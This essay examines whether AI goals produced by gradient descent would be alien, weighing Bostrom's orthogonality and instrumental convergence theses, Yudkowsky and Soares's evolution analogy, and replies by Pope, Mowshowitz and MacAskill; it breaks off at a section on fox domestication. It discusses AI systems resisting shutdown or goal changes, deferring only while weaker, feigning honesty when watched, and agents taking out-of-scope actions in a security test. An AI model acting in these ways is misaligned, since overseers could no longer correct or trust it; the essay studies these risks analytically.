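# Would a mind shaped by training instead of evolution be alien, and can its goals be predicted?

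## The argument that AI minds would be alien

Natural selection shaped human motives in primates that lived in groups, whereas developers shape the motives of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, to the extent it has any, by adjusting a very large computer program until its output scores well. Some researchers infer from this difference that an advanced AI would want things no human wants, and that nobody could predict what they would be. Others reply that AI systems learn from human writing and under human supervision, so their motives will be familiar, or at least steerable. In this dispute, a "motive" means a disposition to choose actions because the agent expects them to bring about a certain outcome, whether or not the agent has feelings.

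### How selection and training work

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they lead to more surviving offspring. *the selfish machine*, an essay on AI and evolution, lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for it as variation in traits, heritability of those traits, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on them. A gene that helps its carriers leave descendants spreads without anyone choosing that outcome, and so do the wants and fears the gene helps to build.

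A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, behaves as it does because of a long list of numbers called parameters. Training starts with random values, as the mathematics-teaching site 3Blue1Brown explains, so the first output is useless. The programmer supplies a cost function, a formula that gives a large number for bad output and a small one for good output. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the cost, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, one step is

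$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the cost, ∇L for the list of slopes (one per parameter) and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

A language model, the kind of network that powers chatbots, first goes through pretraining, the longest stage, in which it learns to predict human-written text. Training penalizes the model heavily when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Later stages usually include reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's actions and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that developers increasingly get their gains from these later stages, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

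The training score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that capable systems often find unintended ways to get a high score. No one writes a motive into the network. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, emphasise this in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They write that gradient descent amplifies whatever mechanism most easily improves measured behaviour, whether or not the programmer would have wanted it. Natural selection and gradient descent both exert selection pressure, meaning that they make some behaviours, and whatever causes them, more likely to persist.

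### Three things "alien" can mean

Writers on AI use the word "alien" loosely. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) find that writers have recently applied it to an unfamiliar mix of abilities, to goals that diverge from human intentions, and to ideas that people can understand but were unlikely to think of. They add the possibility that a model may use distinctions for which no human concept exists.

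When asking what an AI will want, it helps to distinguish between alien concepts, alien motivations and alien behaviour in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Orthogonality* describes an imaginary AI that takes whatever action leads to the largest number of tiny titanium cubes. It could pass a written ethics exam, perhaps with a better mark than any human, because it could calculate which action is most moral, but its actions would not depend on the result. This AI handles human concepts well but has a motivation no human has.

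We can infer little about what an AI wants from the unfamiliar way it works. Pierucci and colleagues cite a finding that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use the circle in arithmetic. That may be an unexpected way to represent Tuesday, but the concept is the same, and an agent could represent it that way while wanting exactly what its user wants.

An AI system can look human in every situation its developers thought to include in training and then behave unlike a human in others. Researchers call a change between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets later a distribution shift. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, treats this as the central difficulty. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume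 that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new cases as a person would.

### The argument from the size of mind space

The older version of the argument starts from the range of minds that could exist. Yudkowsky gave it its usual form in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it for an academic journal: Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

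1. All human beings share one brain design, so human minds occupy a small region in the space of possible minds.
2. That space is vastly larger than the human region, and it contains minds that combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.
3. Nothing ties an artificial mind to the human region.

The cautious version of the conclusion is that no one should assume an AI has human motives, while the bolder version is that its motives will probably be alien.

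The argument that humans share a common design rests on sexual reproduction. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a complex adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. The chance that one individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the genes almost never produce their joint benefit and selection barely favours them. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only gradually, because each gene must be nearly universal before another that depends on it can spread. By the time an adaptation is complex, nearly everyone has it. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides make the same argument in scholarly form in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, and add that a shared design is compatible with each person being genetically unique.

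Readers of Yudkowsky's post found holes in it. A gene can spread while only a fifth of the population carries the gene it depends on, since that merely cuts the selection pressure to a fifth. Some gene variants are also useful only while they are rare, which can keep several personality types in circulation indefinitely. These objections loosen the human cluster without dispersing it. Bostrom's illustration is that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem worlds apart to us, yet nobody could easily tell whose brain was whose if the two lay side by side. (He concedes in a footnote that differences too small to see can matter a great deal to how a brain functions.)

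Yudkowsky estimated that descriptions of a trillion bits or less could specify about 2 to the power of a trillion minds. Each of those minds is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim about at least one mind to be true. He also suggested that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia, since humans and petunias share some very old molecular machinery. That comparison is weaker than the count. One reader pointed out that an English novel is more like a Russian novel than like an English menu, even though every English document contains the word "the". How similar two minds are depends on which features one compares, and having parts in common is poor evidence that they want the same things.

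The second half of premise 2, about intelligence and goals, is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. *Orthogonality* argues that a competent person who badly needed money could work out how to make titanium cubes efficiently, and that the same calculations would work equally well in another mind where they led directly to action. That mind would make cubes for no further reason.

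Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The most common objection is that genuine intelligence weighs many considerations and would see past any single-minded goal. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down public arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four speakers who held this view. The objection depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be a superb planner. If "genuine intelligence" includes good judgement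 about what is worth wanting, it excludes cube-making, but the worry still applies to systems that have the planning skill without the judgement.

To support the last premise, Bostrom argues that an AI's motives can be less human-like than those of an intelligent extraterrestrial. Because the extraterrestrial evolved, it would not be very surprising if it had motives related to food, temperature, injury, predators or protecting its young. If it came from a social species, it might well be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

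### What size cannot settle

The comparison with the extraterrestrial is persuasive, but it does not depend on how many minds are possible. Bostrom predicts the extraterrestrial's motives only from the fact that it evolved. His prediction therefore rests entirely on knowing the process that produced the mind, which points to the main gap in the argument.

Write M for the set of possible minds and H for the human-like ones among them. Premises 1 and 2 say that H is a tiny fraction of M. What anyone building an AI needs to know is something else, the probability that their method of building it ends up inside H:

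$$P(H) = \sum_{m \in H} p(m)$$

Here p(m) is the probability that this particular method produces the mind m. P(H) equals H's share of M only if the method is equally likely to produce every mind, and no real method is. For example, nearly every possible string of a thousand letters is gibberish, but people type thousand-letter passages of English every day.

Showing that AI minds will probably be alien requires facts about training, as the argument's proponents mostly knew. In 2008, Yudkowsky advised against generalising over all possible minds, in either direction, which supports only a more cautious conclusion. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what is practically easy. *Orthogonality* concedes that the thesis does not address how hard it is to create an AI with one goal rather than another. Pierucci and colleagues prove that a network can contain more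 distinctions than finite human descriptions can pick out, but they say that whether trained models use any of the surplus is an empirical question.

Colin Allen made a version of this objection in a 2012 commentary published with Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* in the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. Allen agreed that engineering, like evolution, explores only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. But he wrote that both are "historically-bound", because they modify inherited designs. An engineer starts with a target and a choice of existing platforms, then tests and refines. Allen asked which engineering pathway would lead to advanced AI, since different pathways would lead to different failures.

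This seems right, so the size of the space of possible minds does not by itself show that AI minds would be alien. But they could still fall outside the human range, because the history that constrains engineers consists of network designs, cost functions and training data. An AI would get human motives only if something in that history carried them.

There is direct evidence that neural networks favour a small fraction of the functions they could compute. A Boolean function takes several yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes or a no. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and most have no pattern. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez and colleagues set the parameters of untrained networks at random and found that simple functions came up far more often than they would if every function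 were equally likely. The bias requires many more parameter settings than functions, so that some functions can result from far more settings than others. The review in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) cites several other papers that report the same bias. Goals are very different from Boolean functions, and a simple goal need not be a human one, but the result shows that counting possibilities can be a very misleading way to judge which are likely.

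### Arguments from the process

Yudkowsky and Soares have since tried to supply the missing facts. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of their 2025 supplements, begins by comparing what natural selection and gradient descent adjust. Natural selection works on a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases (some 750 megabytes), which has to direct the growth of an entire brain. Gradient descent directly adjusts all of the network's billions or trillions of parameters with each batch of text.

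They think the genome's limited capacity is partly why some humans are sincerely honest and friendly. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive. The genome couldn't hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were the simpler solution. A neural network can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it can talk like a friend without being one.

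The argument is clever but so far a conjecture, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that they "suspect" it. Having room for a complicated solution does not prove that training will find one. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent also has some bias toward simple solutions, and their argument depends on how strong that bias is, which they do not measure. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, goes further in the other direction. She writes in *AI is found, not designed* that natural selection and gradient descent are basically the same process, since both take small local steps toward whatever scores better. She cites work by Oly Sourbut on the conditions under which the two would give identical results. Her point holds for the search rule, but Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what the rule operates on, and the same rule will produce different results when it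 operates on different things. Elmore does not find the similarity reassuring. She complains that developers do not know what they are doing when they pick minds out of the space of possible minds.

Those alarmed about AI also disagree about which goals training favours. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky and Soares now hold that the only preferences gradient descent makes disproportionately easy to create are complex, weird and unintended ones. They most likely have different processes in mind. Bostrom's example fits an AI whose programmer specifies its goal, and a simple goal is easier to specify. Under gradient descent nobody specifies the goal, and the AI ends up with whatever goals happened to accompany a good score. Pachocki describes current AI as "grown more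 than designed", which favours Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Both views predict non-human motives, but someone who prepared for an AI with one simple goal would be looking for the wrong thing in a system with many odd, loosely related drives.

### Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

The premise that AI did not evolve can also support optimism. *Why They Disagree* records five speakers who reasoned that natural selection, not intelligence, gave humans their taste for dominance. Because AI did not evolve, they argued, it has no built-in drive to survive or dominate, and so no motive to threaten anyone. This argument has the same fault as the argument from size, since the absence of evolution does not show what training produces. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a further objection. It holds that some means are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent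 agents would pursue them.

An agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi has no fear of death, but it has a reason to keep running, because it will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, because its future self would then not care about pi. Greater intelligence, better technology and more computers would all help it calculate more digits. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could use unlimited resources to check that it had made 32, provided the checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

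Bostrom limits the thesis in two ways. It predicts what an agent will seek but not the plan it will use, and that plan may be one no human would think of. An agent that faces rivals of similar power may also have weaker reasons to expand.

He then argues that the pi-calculator will cooperate with humans if they make cooperation the best way for it to get its digits, but will turn on them as soon as it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity. Its deference, meaning its willingness to give way to another agent or follow that agent's instructions, is conditional because it lasts only while the other agent is stronger. Unconditional deference would not depend on strength. This distinction matters for every attempt to train obedience, because the two kinds of deference look the same from outside while the AI is weaker. A penalty for competing with stronger agents could produce either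 kind, and the trainers would be unable to tell which.

### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom did not conclude that an AI's goals are unknowable. He named three ways to forecast them.

One way to predict an agent is from its design. If the builders can reliably give an agent the goal they intend, then anyone who knows their intentions can predict what it will do. This would have worked only partly in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to a rule against social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings. Someone predicting from the builders' intentions would have correctly expected the agents to follow that rule,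 but would not have expected the break-in.

Another way to predict a mind's goals is to look at what it inherited. Bostrom's example is a detailed copy of a human brain in software, which might keep the motivations of the original person unless the copying or later enhancement corrupted them. Language models resemble this case only loosely at best, since they learn from human writing and not from a human brain. Developers still rely on what models inherit from that writing. Pachocki describes methods that steer a model toward the well-behaved part of what it absorbed in pretraining, but he warns that with enough further training on very hard objectives, a model can learn to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective.

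The remaining route to prediction is instrumental convergence, which requires no knowledge of the final goal. The standard example is an AI that resists shutdown because it has work to finish. Some tests have produced self-preserving behaviour, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) attributes it to the combination of goal, environment and available actions, not to an inner will to exist. That fits Bostrom's thesis, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Apollo Research, which runs such tests, says its own measure whether a model can recognise scheming as a way to reach its goal, not whether it is inclined to scheme. Researchers at Palisade, another testing group, suggest instead that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, by rewarding the right final answer, may teach a model to get round any obstacle, including instructions. The two explanations imply different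 behaviour when staying switched on does nothing for the task. An agent that reasons from its goal would then let itself be shut down, while one with a trained habit of getting round obstacles might still resist.

All three routes can be checked against selection processes whose products already exist. The oldest, evolution, produced human beings, who want many things besides spreading their genes.

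## What natural selection produced in humans

Natural selection is the only known process that has produced a general intelligence, so both sides of the dispute over AI motives often cite it. It favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception and drink diet cola. Yudkowsky and Soares build a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on that mismatch. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter uses evolution to warn against assuming that a developer who keeps selecting AIs for friendly responses will end up with friendly AIs.

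### From fitness to proxies

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. Relatives count because a gene can spread by making its carrier help others who probably carry it too. The usual condition is

$$rB > C$$

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). A gene for giving up one child to help a sister therefore spreads only if she gains more than two.

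A gene becomes more common when its carriers leave more surviving offspring than carriers of rival genes do, and no animal has to want this for it to happen. If dark moths leave four surviving offspring each and light moths three, a population that starts with ten of each will be about 88 percent dark after seven generations (4⁷/(4⁷ + 3⁷)), ignoring the complications of mating.

Our ancestors could not have aimed at fitness, because they had no concept of a gene. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, notes that nobody had heard of DNA before the 19th or 20th century. Selection instead favoured brains that wanted things that usually accompanied leaving descendants. A proxy is something of this kind, which accompanied success during selection and which the organism came to pursue for its own sake. Sweetness indicated calories, sex led to children, status improved access to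 food and mates, and friends helped in bad years.

Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, provides sweetness without calories, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. People took to both inventions, and few feel cheated by them. That reaction is evidence that people want sweetness and sex for their own sake. Anyone who wanted only the calories would find sucralose pointless, and anyone who wanted as many copies of their genes as possible would avoid contraception. Before these inventions, the motives would have been very hard to tell apart. An observer watching a forager eat figs could not have known whether she wanted sweetness, calories or descendants.

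The book also draws a lesson about prediction from an example that *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* recounts, in which people evolved a taste for sugar and now like ice cream, a food their ancestors never encountered. Someone who knew only that selection favours descendants would have had trouble predicting ice cream, but it would have been easy for someone who knew that people like sweet and fatty food. So the hard part is identifying the proxy in advance. A broken proxy also need not do harm by the original standard. Where people are more likely to fall ill from too much sugar than too little, those who switch to sucralose may leave just as many descendants as those who don't.

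Contraception is a less clear example than it looks. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. Parents also limited their families by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful labour. This suggests that selection gave people several desires, including to have children and to look after them, and that people weigh these desires against each other according to circumstances. A modern couple who stop at two children may be doing the same.

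How badly natural selection missed its target depends on how one describes that target. It missed fitness by a long way, since hardly anyone tries to maximise the share of their genes in the next generation, but it mostly hit if the target was a collection of traits such as caring for one's children. The second description is also more faithful to the biology, because the traits that selection favours change with the surroundings. For example, soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see in English cities, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to light ones. Unlike natural selection, a developer can keep favouring the same traits throughout training.

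That difference is real but only somewhat reassuring, because developers usually care about what the score is meant to measure. An AI that kept wanting whatever had accompanied high scores would count as a success under the second description, but it still wouldn't be what they were trying to build.

### The case for calling humans a success

*Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that the example supports the opposite conclusion, because only the final score matters and the human score is, by its estimate, more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way, but they haven't. The post adds that some people, such as nobles in the past who cared about their bloodlines, do seem to pursue something like fitness on purpose.

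Readers objected that selection does not favour large populations. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. A will still spread to everyone, even if the species dies out as a result. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous. The post's author answered that selection also acts between groups, which works against genes that ruin their hosts. Both effects exist, but the readers seem right that competition within a species has the larger effect, so the size of the human population is a poor measure of what selection favoured.

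The absence of ruins is also weak evidence. Only one species is known to have built a technological civilisation, and it did so very recently, so nobody can tell what usually happens to such species. The post does establish that agents with the "wrong" motives can score very highly for a very long time. This would reassure a developer more if the score held up once the agents gained new options, but one commenter on the post noted that people with the most control over family size tend to have smaller families.

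### An account of how kindness arose

People are glad to have some of the traits that selection produced by accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain where kindness came from and why they do not expect an AI to have it.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, primates who lived in groups needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each primate could use its own brain as a guide because it worked much like the others. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors evolved a special mode of thought for this, in which the brain takes on another individual's preferences and knowledge and then thinks as it normally would. This mode is not fully separate from a person's own feelings, so someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe winces. Selection may later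 have led our ancestors to apply the same ability to themselves, which would have given them a concept of self.

On this account, friendship is left over from the need for allies, and romantic love from human mating patterns. Selection shaped both before our ancestors could reason explicitly about whom it was useful to help, so the feelings were imprecise and merged into a general goodwill that can extend to strangers. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives honesty a similar history. People had to look honest before they could judge when a lie was safe, and being honest was a simple way to look honest.

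This also bears on deference. If people had to look loyal to a stronger ally before they could reliably recognise a chance to take over, there would have been selection pressure towards real affection. That pressure doesn't always seem to have produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that selection "sometimes" builds agents who care about honesty, and many seemingly loyal lieutenants in history were waiting for a chance to take power.

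Natural selection might have produced a different result in other circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Selection might have given them an instinct for exact relatedness, so that they favoured a relative who shared 50 percent of their inheritance over one who shared 12.5 percent, and felt nothing for anyone else. There are also examples on Earth, where lions routinely kill other lions' cubs.

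Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all human beings helped end most slavery, and they doubt that universal concern for others was bound to appear without some such belief. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders. They think such concern is much less likely still to appear spontaneously in an AI. Raising an AI like a child wouldn't guarantee it, in their view, because human culture had its effects by acting on human brains.

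A human drive is one of several ways of getting a job done. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* illustrates this with a patch of discoloured ground. A curious person digs because she wants to know what is there. An agent without curiosity could estimate the value of the information instead. If it has learned that one such patch in a hundred hides something worth 500 units, and digging uses resources worth 2, then digging gains it 5 − 2 = 3 units on average. It therefore digs and finds whatever the curious person would have found, but without enjoying the search. Kindness might be replaceable in the same way, since an agent could keep its allies by calculating what each alliance is worth.

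Yudkowsky and Soares call the account of empathy a guess and say that the true history is probably more complicated. They also expect biologists to discover at least one vital cause that nobody has identified yet. This uncertainty is a problem both for anyone who hopes to reproduce kindness by following a recipe and for Yudkowsky and Soares, because if nobody knows which conditions kindness needs, nobody can be sure that AI training lacks them. They could reply that few possible minds are kind, so changing many unknown conditions will probably produce a mind that isn't. But that reply relies on the size of the space of possible minds, from which we can conclude little without facts about the process that produces a mind.

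One part of the account does rest on such a fact. Gradient descent does not start with a human-like brain that it can reuse to imagine humans. An AI has no toes or pain signals, so it has to learn from outside what it means to stub a toe. That removes one route to empathy, but there may be others, particularly for a language model, which acquires human concepts early in training. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* adds that an AI that started out kind might lose the trait as it became smarter and changed itself.

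### What the genome bottleneck explains

In the mechanical part of their case, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the small human genome with a large neural network. Each DNA base is one of four and so carries 2 bits, which gives the genome a capacity of 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At the common size of 2 bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the genome's capacity. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that natural selection could add only a handful of bits to the human genome per generation.

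They therefore suspect that sincere friendliness was a shortcut, and that gradient descent has much less need for it. The premises are sound and the conclusion is plausible, but the inference has at least two weaknesses.

Lions, sharks and cuckoos have a genome bottleneck too. Because all animals share it, the bottleneck cannot explain why humans are kinder to strangers than lions are to cubs. At most, it is one of several conditions for kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the bottleneck to be indispensable, and no known case tests this, because nobody has seen a high-capacity learner evolve in a human-like social world.

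Sequential steps can be scarce as well as storage. *Deep Differences* points out that Llama performs at most about 500 steps in sequence for each word or word-fragment it produces, although it does billions of operations in parallel. An agent that is honest only when honesty benefits it has to keep checking whether it does, which takes up steps that a simply honest agent can use for its task. So there may be some pressure towards sincerity even in a network with unlimited storage for deceptive strategies. Nobody has measured how strong this pressure is, and it weakens in newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since these can take many more steps.

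The order may matter more than the storage. Selection made people honest before they were clever enough to lie well. A language model first learns from text that includes many descriptions of successful deception, and developers reward it for honesty only afterwards. By then, it is already capable of being honest only when someone is watching. This contrast in order supports Yudkowsky and Soares better than the difference in storage does, though it still only shows that the insincere solution is available.

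If the genome is too small to contain a guide to lying, it is also too small to contain a detailed description of a friend. Most of what a person values must therefore develop during life, through experience and other people's teaching, which makes evolution a less obvious counterpart to AI training.

### Pope's objection: two levels of learning

Quintin Pope used this to argue against the whole analogy. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly about a prediction that AI abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while the training that kept the AI well behaved fails to carry over. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often cite how quickly humans went from stone tools to spacecraft.

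Pope answers that human progress accelerated for a reason that does not apply to AI. Evolution works on two levels. An outer process slightly changes the genome once per generation. An inner process, the learning of each individual brain, makes an enormous number of changes during a life, and death then wipes them out. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, which gives roughly 1.2 billion updates per brain for every single update of the genome. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, the figures give

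$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{9}}{10^{4}} \approx 10^{5}$$

so culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

The result depends on treating one brain update as worth about as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks this is conservative, because the brain is probably the better learner, but the two are hard to compare, so the number is best read as "very large". His point would hold even if the number were far off. Developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep what it produces. They don't run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small adjustment to the design, so they have no equally large amount of wasted learning to recover.

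The same two levels undermine the comparison between human motives and AI motives. Write g for a genome and E for the surroundings in which someone grows up. Learning turns these into an adult mind:

$$m = L(g, E)$$

Selection favoured genomes that, in the ancestral environment, grew into minds that left many descendants. A person alive today has a similar genome but grew up in a modern environment, which produced a different mind. The worry about AI is that a single trained network will behave well in training and then badly in new situations. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, so on his account the difference between them is not an example of one system failing after deployment.

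This is a good objection, but it is stronger against some examples than others. An adult forager raised entirely in ancestral conditions would probably like his first spoonful of ice cream. This is a distribution shift in the ordinary sense, because one mind meets a new situation and follows an old proxy. Pope could reply that the craving comes later, because each spoonful sets off a reward signal that trains the brain further. That is true, but the signal was already responding to sweetness and not to what the body needed. Pope's objection does more damage to the example of contraception, because ideas about the right number of children depend much more on upbringing.

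Pope suggests that learning within a lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is. In this comparison, developers play the role of the brain's reward system, and they can choose what to reward. This is more encouraging, because people do tend to end up wanting the kinds of things that their brains reward. But reward doesn't determine their goals precisely, since people with very similar reward systems can become monks or gamblers.

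### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, replied that if modern humans differ from their ancestors because each new training run produces different values, then values depend heavily on the details of the data and training conditions. Developers keep changing both as they build more capable systems, so Mowshowitz did not see why this should reassure anyone.

He also rejected Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. Suppose people had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately and with great determination. Everyone would have counted that as a hopeful sign about training AIs. The opposite finding must then count, at least a little, as a bad sign. Probability theory supports him. Let H be the hypothesis that training for one thing tends to produce agents that want another, and let D be the discovery that humans want things other than fitness. Then

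$$P(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P(D) + P(H \mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D)$$

The prior probability of H is an average of its probability after finding D and its probability after finding the opposite. If finding the opposite would have lowered the probability of H, finding D must raise it.

The equation does not give the size of the update. Pope calls the mismatch an easily predicted consequence of learning on two levels. If so, D was almost certain whether or not H is true of AI training, and observing D should barely change anyone's confidence in H. Mowshowitz is therefore right that there is some evidence, but Pope may still be right that it is weak.

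Pope lists three things that an AI developer would have to do to repeat evolution's mistake: deliberately create an inner learner whose training signal has nothing to do with human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are too strict, because an inner learner would be just as dangerous if it arose by accident, and it would only need to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, not a billion times better. He adds that evolution never stopped supervising human culture. Celibate religious communities, for example, limited their size because their members left no children. That supervision worked tolerably while culture changed slowly and has worked worse as culture has sped up. This seems his most useful point, because it replaces Pope's all-or-nothing conditions with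 a question about the relative speed of AI systems and their overseers, which people can observe.

Another critic disputed the history, arguing that animals already had many ways besides genes to pass things to their offspring, including imitation, chemical signals and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which looks like ample capacity for learning by imitation. If monkeys could already pass on so much, it is odd that they gained so little from it. Perhaps the turning point came when ideas began to spread from brain to brain fast enough to evolve on their own. In that case, a small discovery could have had a sudden and very large effect, and researchers don't understand the event well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

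A reader of that reply countered that these channels are much weaker than speech. A young beaver inherits a dam but no better understanding of how dams work, and imitation shows how to do something without explaining why it works. This is a reasonable defence of Pope's account, but his conclusion is still open to challenge. He argues that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts if we understand why human abilities took off and if the cause is missing from AI development. The first condition is not yet met, because people still disagree about the basics of what happened.

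### What developers can do that evolution could not

In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill put the objection in more practical terms. Developers will be trying to produce AIs that keep behaving well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas evolution was not trying to produce beings that would keep maximising fitness in them. Developers also have tools that evolution lacked. They can watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape a single mind in fine detail throughout its training and see, at least partly, how it works inside. They can also train against a general desire for power or replication, which evolution strongly favoured.

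Jeremy Gillen, who defended the book, thought that this list missed the argument. As he reads the chapter, it uses evolution to illustrate that the relation between what a training run rewards and what the resulting agent wants is complicated, and that nobody understands it well. MacAskill's tools belong to the whole process of developing an AI, in which people examine a result, change something and train again, but they do not make the outcome of a single run more predictable. Gillen sorted the tools into methods for detecting unwanted motives (testing widely and looking inside the AI) and for removing them (finer shaping and training against power-seeking). The book has separate premises about both. It holds that some problems are hard to spot and fix, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs.

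Other readers doubted that the book draws this line so carefully. One asked which of MacAskill's tools could not be part of a single training process, and Gillen clarified that he meant gradient descent running on a fixed set of training data, with nobody intervening. That makes his claim easier to defend but less important, because no company develops a model by starting one run and releasing the result.

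If Gillen is right that evolution shows only that one unsupervised run is hard to predict, then most of the book's pessimism rests on the premises about detecting and fixing problems. Evolution provides little evidence about those premises, because it included no process for detecting unwanted motives. The evidence has to come from attempts to find and correct such motives in actual AI systems.

MacAskill's tools do not easily test how an AI would behave if it had a real opportunity to act without human control. Such an opportunity would be the AI's equivalent of the change that led to contraception and sucralose, when people became able to remake their surroundings and found new ways of satisfying old desires. Developers can stage the opportunity, but a capable AI may suspect a trick. They can also extend its powers a little at a time, but this shows only how it behaves with a little power.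 Developers also may not use the tools they have. Some people who agree with MacAskill that careful training could make an AI's goals more robust do not expect the leading companies to be that careful.

### How far the human case generalises

In *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker treats the mismatch as a law, predicting that the AI's inner goals will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained it for. The other replies that experience flatly contradicts this, because people constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do them. This reply refutes the law but is less reassuring about motives, since a network that does its task under familiar conditions may still have a different goal, as the forager eating figs did.

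We also can't estimate from the human case how often selection produces kindness, or how often it produces something worse. Evolution produced one technological species, and *Deep Differences* itself maintains that a second run from the level of jellyfish would almost certainly turn out differently. But the human case does give us a reason to doubt that an agent wants what its selector wanted just because it behaved well under selection.

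Evolution had no intentions that humans could go against, so it is an odd comparison for a company that has a product in mind. Some critics of the analogy therefore prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding, in which people choose the trait they want and can see what else comes with it.

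## Animals bred for tameness

People have bred animals for thousands of years and have rarely let a dog or bull that attacked them keep breeding. Domestication is therefore selection by a more powerful species against animals that challenge it. Biologists have also run this kind of selection as an experiment.

### The farm-fox experiment

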